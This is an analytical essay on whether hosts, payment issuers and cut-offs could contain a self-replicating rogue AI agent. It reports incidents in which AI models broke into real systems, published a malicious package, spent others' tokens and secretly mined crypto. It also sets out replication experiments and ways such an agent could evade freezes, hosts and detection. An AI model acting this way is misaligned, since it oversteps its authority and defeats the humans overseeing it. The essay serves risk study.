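On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a system that collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, the company announced a review and hired an outside law firm for it.

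On September 25, seven weeks after the newspaper's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled the services. Microsoft had told the Israeli defence ministry late the previous week that it would do so. According to Davies and Abraham, this was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

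By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. Davies and Abraham's sources said that the unit took them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them on AWS. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes, according to their report as quoted in Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *IDF* (2025). Microsoft may well have disabled storage that the unit no longer needed, just as a stablecoin issuer can freeze an address after the money has left.

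Microsoft also disabled only particular subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that the military still controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance work from moving to one of them. An anonymous Israeli security official said the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. The official had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because the data had already been moved and the military had many other subscriptions.

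A narrow cut-off is useful when a customer does a lot of legitimate work on the same platform. Microsoft could stop the services it objected to without interrupting other work, such as its work on Israel's cybersecurity. A host dealing with a rogue agent would instead want to find every account the agent used and close them all at once.

### What a host can see

Microsoft took weeks partly because it did not look at what the unit was storing. Its investigators used the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These contained evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. The stored phone calls would have shown much more directly what the storage was for.

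Any host keeps some information of this kind because it needs it to run the business:

- It has an account name, contact details and a method of payment, any of which could be false or stolen.
- It knows which machines the customer rents, where they are, how long they run and how much they store, because it bills for them.
- It can see which internet addresses the machines exchange data with, and how much. Encryption hides what the messages contain but not where they go or how large they are.
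- It can measure how hard the processors, memory and AI chips are working.

This is enough to show that something large is happening, but rarely enough to show why. If the Israeli unit took a week to move 8,000 terabytes, for instance, the data left at an average of more than 100 gigabits a second, which a host could notice without listening to the calls. But a small company running a customer-service assistant and a rogue agent selling the same service could rent the same chips, keep them equally busy and exchange encrypted messages with much the same websites.

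A host could settle many such cases by looking at the customer's content, but two things can prevent this. One is the host's own privacy promises. Microsoft says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that neither it nor its outside investigators accessed the ministry's content, because it treats customers' privacy as a fundamental right. Smith acknowledged that these commitments kept Microsoft from getting information that *The Guardian*'s sources had. A company could add an emergency exception to such a promise, but customers with secrets to protect might then go elsewhere.

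The other is encryption. A customer can encrypt its stored files with keys that the host doesn't have. A program normally has to decrypt data to work on it, which gives whoever controls the machine a chance to read it, but some cloud machines now keep even their working memory encrypted. A host might be unable to inspect a suspicious program running on one of these machines.

A host can still turn off a machine running an encrypted program, because encryption stops the host from reading the program but doesn't keep it running. The difficulty is knowing which machine to stop. In the cases above, journalists told Microsoft about the surveillance, AWS received reports about posts on Parler, and the websites that Cloudflare dropped were notorious. By the companies' accounts, none of these cases began with a host noticing something odd about a customer's machines.

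A company's local staff may know more than its head office about how customers use its services. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reported in 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has since expanded its internal reporting portal so that employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. It is also strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts. Such checks work when a customer negotiates with a sales team, but an AI agent renting one server through a web page would not go through them.

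## What a rogue agent would need and how a company could recognise it

To keep running outside human control, an AI agent would need a model, a computer to run it on, an income and a way to pay. Companies can withhold these only if the agent gets them from companies and someone can tell it apart from other customers.

Researchers started studying these needs before any model could plausibly meet them. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, which tests four skills: obtaining resources, getting a model out of its developer's systems, installing it on new computers, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026)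 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. But RepliBench scores each skill separately, and a model that has all four may still fail to use them in sequence.

### The model, the computer and the rent

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. The developers of the most capable models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. A developer can stop an agent that relies on this access by closing its account. To escape that control, the agent would have to steal the weights.

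An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't have this problem. The developers of these models, such as Alibaba with its Qwen series, publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot switch off the copies. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it, even though they could have copied them from the machine they were on.

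The hardware is cheap to rent. According to Air and colleagues, a mid-sized Qwen model needs two AI chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour in total, and a smaller one needs a single older chip, which rents for $1 to $2. Over a 30-day month, that is $3,600 to $5,760 for the larger model and $720 to $1,440 for the smaller one. A stolen frontier model would probably cost much more to run. An agent on the smaller model could pay a month's rent with about a thousandth of one of the million-dollar balances that make up most of the value Tether freezes.

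It is less clear where the agent would get even that. It could sell services, trade or steal, but there is little evidence so far that agents trade on their own. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* covers a study of more than 1,900 crypto projects that advertise AI agents. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an agent was making trades by itself, though their tokens had a combined valuation of more than $3 billion. Allen and colleagues, from the same research group, are also sceptical that crypto makes agents independent. According to Coin Insider's summary of their survey, *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, a wallet doesn't give an agent intelligence or independent control.

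### Taking a computer instead of renting one

An agent that could break into other people's computers and run there would not have to pay for hosting, so freezing its money would do little to stop it. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether current models can do this from start to finish.

An agent started with one machine and had to break into another, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. The target was a website with a common kind of security flaw, which the agent had to find by itself. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model answered requests on its new machine. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they can't access their own weights, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI.

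| Model doing the work | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Excluding refusals raises the models' success rates. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of attempts when refusals were counted. Excluding them is still the right way to measure ability, because Air and colleagues found that rewording the task got past many refusals, and anyone can train refusals out of an open-weight model.

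In a separate demonstration, researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to a Qwen model on the first. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in two hours and 41 minutes without further human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. With a larger Qwen model, success rates at the second and third steps of a chain were only 9% and 6%.

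The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had left the machine's login details where an intruder would find them. They also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside a test, the agent would have to find a vulnerable server with enough AI chips to run the model, and few servers reachable from the internet have them. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. If so, most agents would have to rent servers, at least for now, and the premise that they need money is reasonably sound.

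A rogue agent whose attacks often fail can still succeed by trying repeatedly. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by itself, in an isolated network. Single attacks often failed, but the worm's copies could keep trying difficult targets until one of them got in. It is a separate question whether such a worm could multiply faster than companies could stop it.

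These tests measure ability. It is harder to test whether a model would try to replicate without being told to, and the evidence is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw success rates on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no spontaneous attempts. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets up a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service the agent is responsible for. In such a test, copying may just be a good way to do the assigned job, so it is weak evidence of a wish to survive. The extra copies would take up just as many of a host's machines whatever the reason for them.

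### Agents that went looking for money

The best-documented case of an agent seeking money on the real internet comes from Anthropic's tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left them connected.

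In one of these exercises, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. It needed an account there, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. After failing to find a free number, it tried to buy one by using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

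Ordinary sign-up checks held the model up for a long time but did not stop it. It settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 recorded actions and published the package at about action 1,400. It got around its lack of money by finding something free.

It is unclear what the model thought it was doing. It usually described the internet as simulated, and once reasoned that a simulated payment service might have a button for faking payments. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed the internet was simulated, but later concluded that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on, because there was strong evidence that the internet was real. Either way, the money was for the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that none of the models in the first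 three incidents tried to copy itself out of the test.

Anthropic's assessment omits a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access.

The OpenAI model described earlier did get hold of funds when it spent someone else's test tokens. Grigera Naón reports that the model considered whether it had permission to use the account and decided this was acceptable because the password was public and the tokens had no cash value. In July, other OpenAI models got out of an isolated test and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Access to those servers would have been more useful than the tokens to an agent trying to survive.

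The third way to get money was mining, in which computers earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations for a blockchain. Researchers connected with Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, which they present in *Let It Flow* (2025). Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. It used chips meant for its own training, and Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that the task did not require this.

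None of these agents paid for the computers it ran on, which its developers or testers provided. Mythos 5 failed to get money, OpenAI's model spent worthless tokens on an assigned task, and ROME mined on its developers' hardware. These cases were all accidents during training or testing, so they don't rule out that somebody has deliberately launched an agent that pays for its own computing.

An agent might look for money even if it has no desire for independence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for solving problems, or appearing to, by whatever means they can find. If the next step costs money, this training could lead a model to look for some.

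### How legitimate agents pay

An agent with money still needs a way to spend it, and developers have been building payment systems for agents that do have owners. The x402 protocol takes its name from an old web error code, 402, that means "payment required". A purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software asks a website for something, such as a piece of data.
2. The website answers with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
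3. The software signs a payment with the key to its wallet and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The website, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature, settles the payment on a blockchain and delivers the data.

The agent doesn't need an account or a name. A person may have given it the money and set a budget, but the protocol works the same way if nobody did.

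Card networks take a different approach. CoinGeek lists Mastercard alongside Coinbase among the companies with new services for agents in June 2026. In the card networks' schemes, the agent generally pays with a substitute card number linked to a cardholder who has approved its use. A bank has already checked that person's identity, so an agent with no owner would have to borrow, steal or fraudulently obtain a card. Stablecoins would be the easier option. (This is an inference, as are the remarks below about how companies might detect rogue agents.)

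The market for these payments is tiny and dominated by one stablecoin. ALAIN AI Lab's *The 15 Trillion Dollar AI Agent Economy Cannot Function Without Crypto* (2026), citing the crypto trading firm Keyrock, reports that agents made about 176 million payments worth $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, 98.6% of them in USDC. It gives the average payment as 31 cents, but its totals work out at 41 cents.

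If those figures are right, one company, Circle, can freeze almost all the money that agents spend on blockchains. This makes the containment argument look stronger for agents than for thieves, who try to get out of stablecoins as soon as they can. An agent that kept its savings in ether would still need USDC to buy from sellers that accept nothing else. But Circle is the more reluctant of the two big issuers and has historically frozen far less than Tether.

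The same systems also make a rogue agent harder to tell apart from ordinary software. A few years ago, an address that made small payments every few minutes, day and night, might have looked odd, but now it looks like an x402 customer. At 41 cents a payment, an agent on the cheapest hardware described above would have to make about 1,700 to 3,500 sales a month to cover its rent, or one every 12 to 25 minutes. An ordinary company's software could easily make sales that often.

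An agent is rogue if it has no owner, but the ledger doesn't show whether it has one. Circle can see that an address paid a website 40 cents at three in the morning, but not whether anyone is responsible for the payment. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, points out that the regulators who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not expect software to make financial transactions with no human involved. Those rules therefore give companies little help in deciding which software to worry about.

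### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a cloud host or issuer builds a detector anyway. It has 10 million customers, and 100 of them are rogue agents. The detector catches 95% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other customers, which would be an excellent result. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

The detector flags 95 of the 100 rogue agents. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 customers, which is about 10,000 innocent people and companies. Of the roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are correct, or 0.94%. A company that cut off every flagged customer would cut off more than 100 innocent customers for each rogue agent.

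This happens because rogue agents are so rare, and it has little to do with how many of them the detector misses. If *r* is the number of rogue agents, *n* the number of other customers, *d* the share of rogue agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of others that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

*rd* / (*rd* + *nf*).

When *n* is 100,000 times as large as *r*, the false alarms swamp everything else unless *f* is extremely small.

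| Case | Rogue agents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every rogue agent | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| It wrongly flags 0.001% of others | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Only one customer is a rogue agent | About 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

To be right even half the time, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary customer in 100,000.

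A company could have staff review each flag before deciding whether to cut off the customer. At half an hour each, the 10,095 flags would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work, which a large cloud company could afford. But the reviewer would need information that the detector didn't have. A host often can't look inside a customer's machines, and an issuer sees only addresses and payments.

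A second automatic check could help too. If it also caught 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 1% of other customers, about 90 agents and 100 ordinary customers would fail both checks, so nearly half of those flagged by both would be rogue agents. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful, because a start-up that runs AI agents around the clock would probably set off both for the same reason.

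Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how rare serious cases can be among flagged transcripts. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Those incidents involved seven test runs, or about one for every 1.3 million transcripts reviewed. The other flagged transcripts weren't false accusations, since using the internet isn't misconduct, but Anthropic still had to sort through them.

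Anthropic was also in a far better position than a host or issuer would be, because it had complete records of what its models did, including their written reasoning, and could spend weeks on the search. Even so, it found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

### Evidence that narrows the search

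In the Binance theft, the stolen money led to particular addresses, so nobody had to pick a thief out of 10 million customers. A company would need a similar starting point to recognise a rogue agent with much confidence.

A developer's report of stolen weights could provide one. Suppose the developer can tell a host when the file left, how large it was and roughly where it went. Suppose this narrows the search from 10 million customers to 1,000, one of which is the rogue agent. The detector from the example would have a 95% chance of flagging the agent and would wrongly flag about one other customer. Nearly half its flags would be right, up from less than 1%, even though the detector is no better. With only two or three flags, the host could also contact each customer and ask who is responsible for the machines.

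The developer might also be able to supply a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, a short code computed from its contents. A host that found a match could be almost certain that it had a copy of the stolen file. The method fails if the agent has encrypted or altered its copy, and it requires a host willing to scan customers' storage.

Victims of an agent's attacks are another good source of information. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on AI chips and network scanning as signs that an agent is copying itself. The first two are weak evidence, because companies that run AI models routinely move large files and keep their chips busy. Scanning strangers' networks for weaknesses is much rarer among honest customers, and the owners of those networks may complain about it. A host wouldn't have to work out that the culprit was an AI, since breaking into other people's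 systems violates its terms in any case.

ROME's developers discovered its crypto mining in much this way. Particle.news' *Alibaba-Affiliated AI Agent ROME Caught Diverting GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* reports that alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall led them to it. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the developers first took the activity for a conventional security breach and only later traced it to the model.

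Both developers and victims can be slow to notice rogue agents. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its model had spent someone else's tokens. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company discovered and disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" only months afterwards. Anthropic found its January incident in August. It also contacted the organisations that its models had broken into in the first three incidents, and the two it reached had not noticed. By contrast, an agent in Air and colleagues' tests needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself.

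If an agent ran on an open-weight model, no developer would have a theft of weights to report. If it also paid for its servers with money from honest work, companies would again have to search all 10 million customers to find it, unless someone who knew how it had started came forward.

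## How far cut-offs could contain a rogue agent

Suppose companies have recognised a rogue agent. Two premises of the containment argument are still open. The companies have to act before the agent moves its money or starts another copy, and the agent must have no adequate substitute for what they take away. Both premises are weaker for money than for computing power. (Everything below about AI agents is inference, apart from the experiments and published models.)

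### Replacing money

In the Binance theft, Tether made its first freeze 23 minutes after the first warning. That was quick for a company, but a program can exchange a payment for ether within a minute or so of receiving it. An issuer would therefore mostly freeze money the agent had kept in stablecoins, for instance to pay a bill.

Exchanging a day's income might cost the agent 1% of it or less, compared with the 12% that the Binance thieves lost on their huge, hurried sale. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine AI systems that could pay for their own operation. They consider crypto wallets necessary for such systems because nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain. That doesn't protect any stablecoins in the wallet.

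Small balances also give an agent some protection, because investigators focus on large sums. Most of the value that Tether freezes is in balances of a million dollars or more, and one copy of an agent might keep a few hundred dollars.

Much depends on whether the copies pool their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: every copy has its own wallet, all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one. If 100 copies kept $200 each at one shared address, a single freeze would take $20,000. If they kept it separately, the issuer would have to find 100 addresses. Qu and colleagues expect the shared arrangements to appear first, because they let the developer take a profit. That would help issuers, and it would also give the police a person to look for. (An agent whose developer can still empty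 its wallet is only doubtfully rogue.)

A human accomplice could replace nearly everything that a freeze or block takes away. Someone with a passport and a bank account can pass identity checks and pay bills, and the companies would see an ordinary customer. But the agent would then depend on that person, who might steal the money, go to the police or get arrested.

To exchange a few hundred dollars, the agent would need only a few minutes on one willing service like eXch, which traded for the Bybit thieves.

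Because of these substitutes, freezes and blocks alone would probably not leave a competent agent without money. They would work against a careless agent, or one whose developer had built it to keep all its money in USDC.

### Replacing computers

Losing its cloud host is more serious for an agent, because the program stops. Qu and colleagues divide the path to full independence into four levels. At the second level, an agent earns enough to cover its costs but still runs at one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. At the third level, it can start copies of itself elsewhere, so it no longer depends on any single machine. It then survives as long as it starts copies faster than companies take them down.

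The best evidence that an agent dropped by its host would struggle to find another concerns identity checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably pass the checks that cloud companies make before giving a customer access. Allen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models could set up machines at cloud providers but had particular trouble verifying an identity. Newer models have since overtaken those described in both findings, and identity checks can only stop an agent at hosts that require them. According to Qu and colleagues, some cloud services already accept cryptocurrency, as do some companies that sell access to language models.

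Smaller hosts have plenty of room. When Air and colleagues had a model copy itself across four machines, they rented the machines from three providers, none of them among the big three. At $40 a day each, 10,000 copies would spend about $36 million a quarter, less than 0.06% of the $65 billion that businesses spend outside the three largest cloud companies. (Most of that $65 billion doesn't buy AI chips, so the copies would be more conspicuous than this makes them look.)

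An agent running on hacked machines pays no host, so hosts' billing departments can't cut it off. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy carried everything it needed, so it would keep running if someone shut down the machine that had created it. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect a break-in, according to a 2024 figure they quote from the security company Mandiant. Cutting the agent off would also be up to the owners of the hacked machines instead of a few large hosts. Those owners would want it gone, but most have never heard of it and don't know it is there.

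Few vulnerable servers have enough AI chips for an agent to spread this way. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), written for Anthropic, tests whether small models could instead run on cheap household devices such as TV boxes, which are far more common and which hardly anyone monitors. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, from the open-weight GLM-5.2 upwards, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. In October, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

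No company could switch off such a population, because it would have no central point. But it might take days to double, and a small model on a TV box is a much weaker agent than a large one in a data centre.

An agent cut off everywhere else could still run on hardware that somebody owns and is willing to lend. The smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests fit on the best consumer graphics cards, so one could run on a home gaming computer, with no cloud host to shut it down. The household's internet provider could disconnect it, but would first have to learn that it was there, and a sympathetic owner is unlikely to report it.

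An agent can thus replace computing power as well as money, but the substitutes are worse, which reduces what it can earn or do. A smaller host may cost more or fail more often, the agent may lose a hacked server when the owner notices, and household devices can run only weak models.

### A simple model of growth and loss

The following example shows how costs like these add up. Its numbers are illustrative, although the rent is realistic.

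A copy of the agent earns $60 a day and spends $40, which is about the daily rent for one older AI chip. It holds $200 in reserve. Each day, companies cut it off with probability *q*, and restarting elsewhere costs $100. If it has run out of money, other copies advance the $100.

If the copy keeps its money in stablecoins, a cut-off means that an issuer freezes the $200 and a host drops the program. Each cut-off therefore costs $300, and the expected daily surplus is

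20 − 300*q*.

This reaches zero when *q* is 6.7%, or one cut-off every 15 days on average.

If the copy converts its income into an unfreezable asset as soon as it arrives, the issuer has nothing to freeze, and a cut-off costs the copy only the $100 restart. If it loses 12% in the conversion, as the Binance thieves did, it keeps $52.80 of each $60, or $12.80 after expenses. Its surplus is then 12.8 − 100*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is 12.8%. With a loss of 1%, which is more realistic for small sums, the surplus is 19.4 − 100*q* and reaches zero when *q* is 19.4%, or roughly one cut-off every five days.

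| Daily chance of a cut-off | Keeps stablecoins | Converts at a 12% loss | Converts at a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | $12.80 | $19.40 |
| 5% | $5.00 | $7.80 | $14.40 |
| 10% | −$10.00 | $2.80 | $9.40 |
| 15% | −$25.00 | −$2.20 | $4.40 |
| 20% | −$40.00 | −$7.20 | −$0.60 |
| Surplus reaches zero at | 6.7% | 12.8% | 19.4% |

Freezing on its own adds to the agent's costs. If no host ever dropped the agent, converting its income at a 1% loss would cost it 60 cents a day, however many addresses the issuers blacklisted. Conversion would have to take a third of its income before the threat of freezes alone could put it out of business.

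A drop, by contrast, costs the agent $100 whatever form its money takes, so enough drops will wipe out any surplus. With drops alone, the agent that keeps stablecoins would break even at 20%. Adding freezes lowers the break-even point to 6.7%, but converting at a 1% loss raises it back to 19.4%.

The surplus also determines how fast the population grows. A new copy needs $300: $100 to start and $200 in reserve. With no cut-offs and a 1% conversion loss, each copy's $19.40 a day pays for 6.5% of a new copy, so the population doubles in about 11 days. If companies cut off 10% of the copies each day, doubling takes about 22 days.

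To stop an agent that converts its income, companies would have to find and drop its copies at a rate of 19.4% a day. That is about three times the rate at which businesses detect break-ins, since the ten-day median for detection corresponds to 6.7% a day if the chance of detection is the same every day. The comparison is loose, because a host looking for a bad customer has a different job from a business looking for an intruder.

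The result also depends heavily on the assumed earnings of $60 a day. If the agent earned $50 a day, the share of copies that companies would have to shut down each day would fall from 19.4% to 9.5%. At $120 a day, it would rise to almost 79%. The evidence on earnings is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. With the example's expenses, that agent would go broke even without cut-offs.

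Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. At the time, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic can cut off anyone who uses that model through its service, but open-weight models are improving too. However, copies of an agent that sell the same service compete for the same customers, so each would earn less as their number grew.

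The example treats each cut-off as a separate event. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI systems whose earnings pay for more copies, notes that a coordinated shutdown can hit a whole lineage (all the copies of one type) at once. Such coordination can matter more than the average rate of loss. If each of 100 copies has a separate 5% chance of being cut off each day, companies remove about five a day and the population keeps growing. If companies instead have a 5% chance each day of cutting off all 100 together, the average loss is the same, but the odds are slightly better than even that no copy is running after two weeks.

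### Whether a small remnant would die out

In the example, a single surviving copy multiplies at the same rate as a thousand. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) shows that this may not hold when agents work together.

Their agents spread by breaking into computers instead of renting them. Time passes in rounds. In each round the agents attempt to gain more machines and succeed with probability *p*. A success adds an average of *κ* new agents for each existing one, and a fraction *μ* of the existing agents is lost to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. The population grows if

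*κp* > *μ*.

Suppose *κ* is 2 and *μ* is 10%. Attempts then have to succeed more than 5% of the time. If companies doubled the losses to 20%, that threshold would rise to 10%.

The number of agents doesn't affect this condition when they work alone, but *p* rises with their number when they share discoveries and divide up the work. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths to try. More agents can search deeper, though with diminishing returns. The population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

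If real agents behaved like this, companies could eliminate them without finding every copy. They would have to push the population below the critical size and keep up the pressure, and the remaining copies would die out. If they stopped while the population was still just above that size, it would recover.

There is some evidence for the collaboration. Crawley and Tanaka report that in the incident in which OpenAI's models ran code on Hugging Face's servers, the agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared vulnerabilities and coordinated their attacks. But Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model, not a quantitative forecast, so nobody knows whether the critical size for any real agent is ten copies or ten thousand. The model also assumes that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that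 larger populations might be easier to notice, which would make growth harder than it is in the model. And an agent that pays for its servers through honest work may gain nothing from having more copies, in which case even one copy could start again.

### The dispute over suppression

On the optimistic view, represented by Denton's "kill switch" argument, an agent that relies on payment systems stops when it loses access to them. Optimists can also point to hosts. Crime may be hard to prevent, but an agent has to deal with businesses to rent AI chips in quantity, and it attracts attention if it spends a lot of money. To matter for long, it would also have to keep up with legitimate AI developers, who have far more computing power and don't have to hide. On this view, an agent of roughly human ability would spend much of its effort surviving at the fringes of the economy.

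Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, takes the opposite view. Segerie starts from much the same arithmetic as the example above: if an AI chip costs $1 an hour, an agent that can reliably earn $1 an hour can begin to multiply. Segerie expects the number of agents to level off eventually, but compares the result to an endemic virus. Segerie argues that restarting every machine at every large cloud company would not be enough, because the agent could spread again from a single copy left dormant on a private computer or relaunched by someone who had kept the model. Segerie concedes that early versions would probably be crude enough for society to stop if they became a serious nuisance.

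The most detailed study of last-resort measures is Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research institute. It assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens catastrophe, and it asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It examines three options:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers might well take this for an attack.
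- The government could try to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the central servers of the domain name system have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could connect by numerical address anyway. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables.
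- Special AI programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer finds this option relatively more promising but highly speculative, since such programs might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread this far. This conclusion does not extend to private cut-offs, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and wrote that they would probably be critical parts of any overall strategy. Vermeer expects narrower measures to do less damage and work better where responders can identify specific targets. Private cut-offs are narrower measures, suited to an earlier stage when the agent is at a limited number of addresses and hosts.

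Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, later proposed a scheme for managing such incidents that puts containment first and destruction afterwards. This approach is more hopeful, but it depends on responders reaching the infrastructure in time. Zhou and Freeman's experiments are less encouraging, because they suggest that an agent might soon not need data centres.

Neither side has a real case to cite so far. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment. AI systems have done the last two, but full escape was still hypothetical in October.

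### Slowing, shrinking and eliminating

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because suppressing an agent can mean three things.

Slowing the agent's growth is easiest. Any cut-off that delays the agent or takes its money does this, even a freeze of a few hundred dollars. In the example, a 10% daily chance of a cut-off doubles the population's doubling time. The extra weeks are valuable mainly if investigators use them to find more copies.

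Shrinking the population is harder, because companies have to keep removing copies faster than the agent replaces them. For the agent that converts at a 1% loss, they would have to find more than 19.4% of the copies every day. Large hosts might manage that on their own machines if they had good leads, but this would probably push the survivors towards smaller hosts and hacked machines, where detection is worse. The share of copies removed each day would then fall as the population shrank, so the population might settle at a low level instead of reaching zero.

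To eliminate the agent, somebody has to reach every copy. Suppose there are 100 copies, and companies have a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100), and on average five survive. If the companies then relaxed, those five would grow back to 100 in about seven weeks at the example's growth rate. The main reason to hope that so few copies would die out instead is Crawley and Tanaka's critical size.

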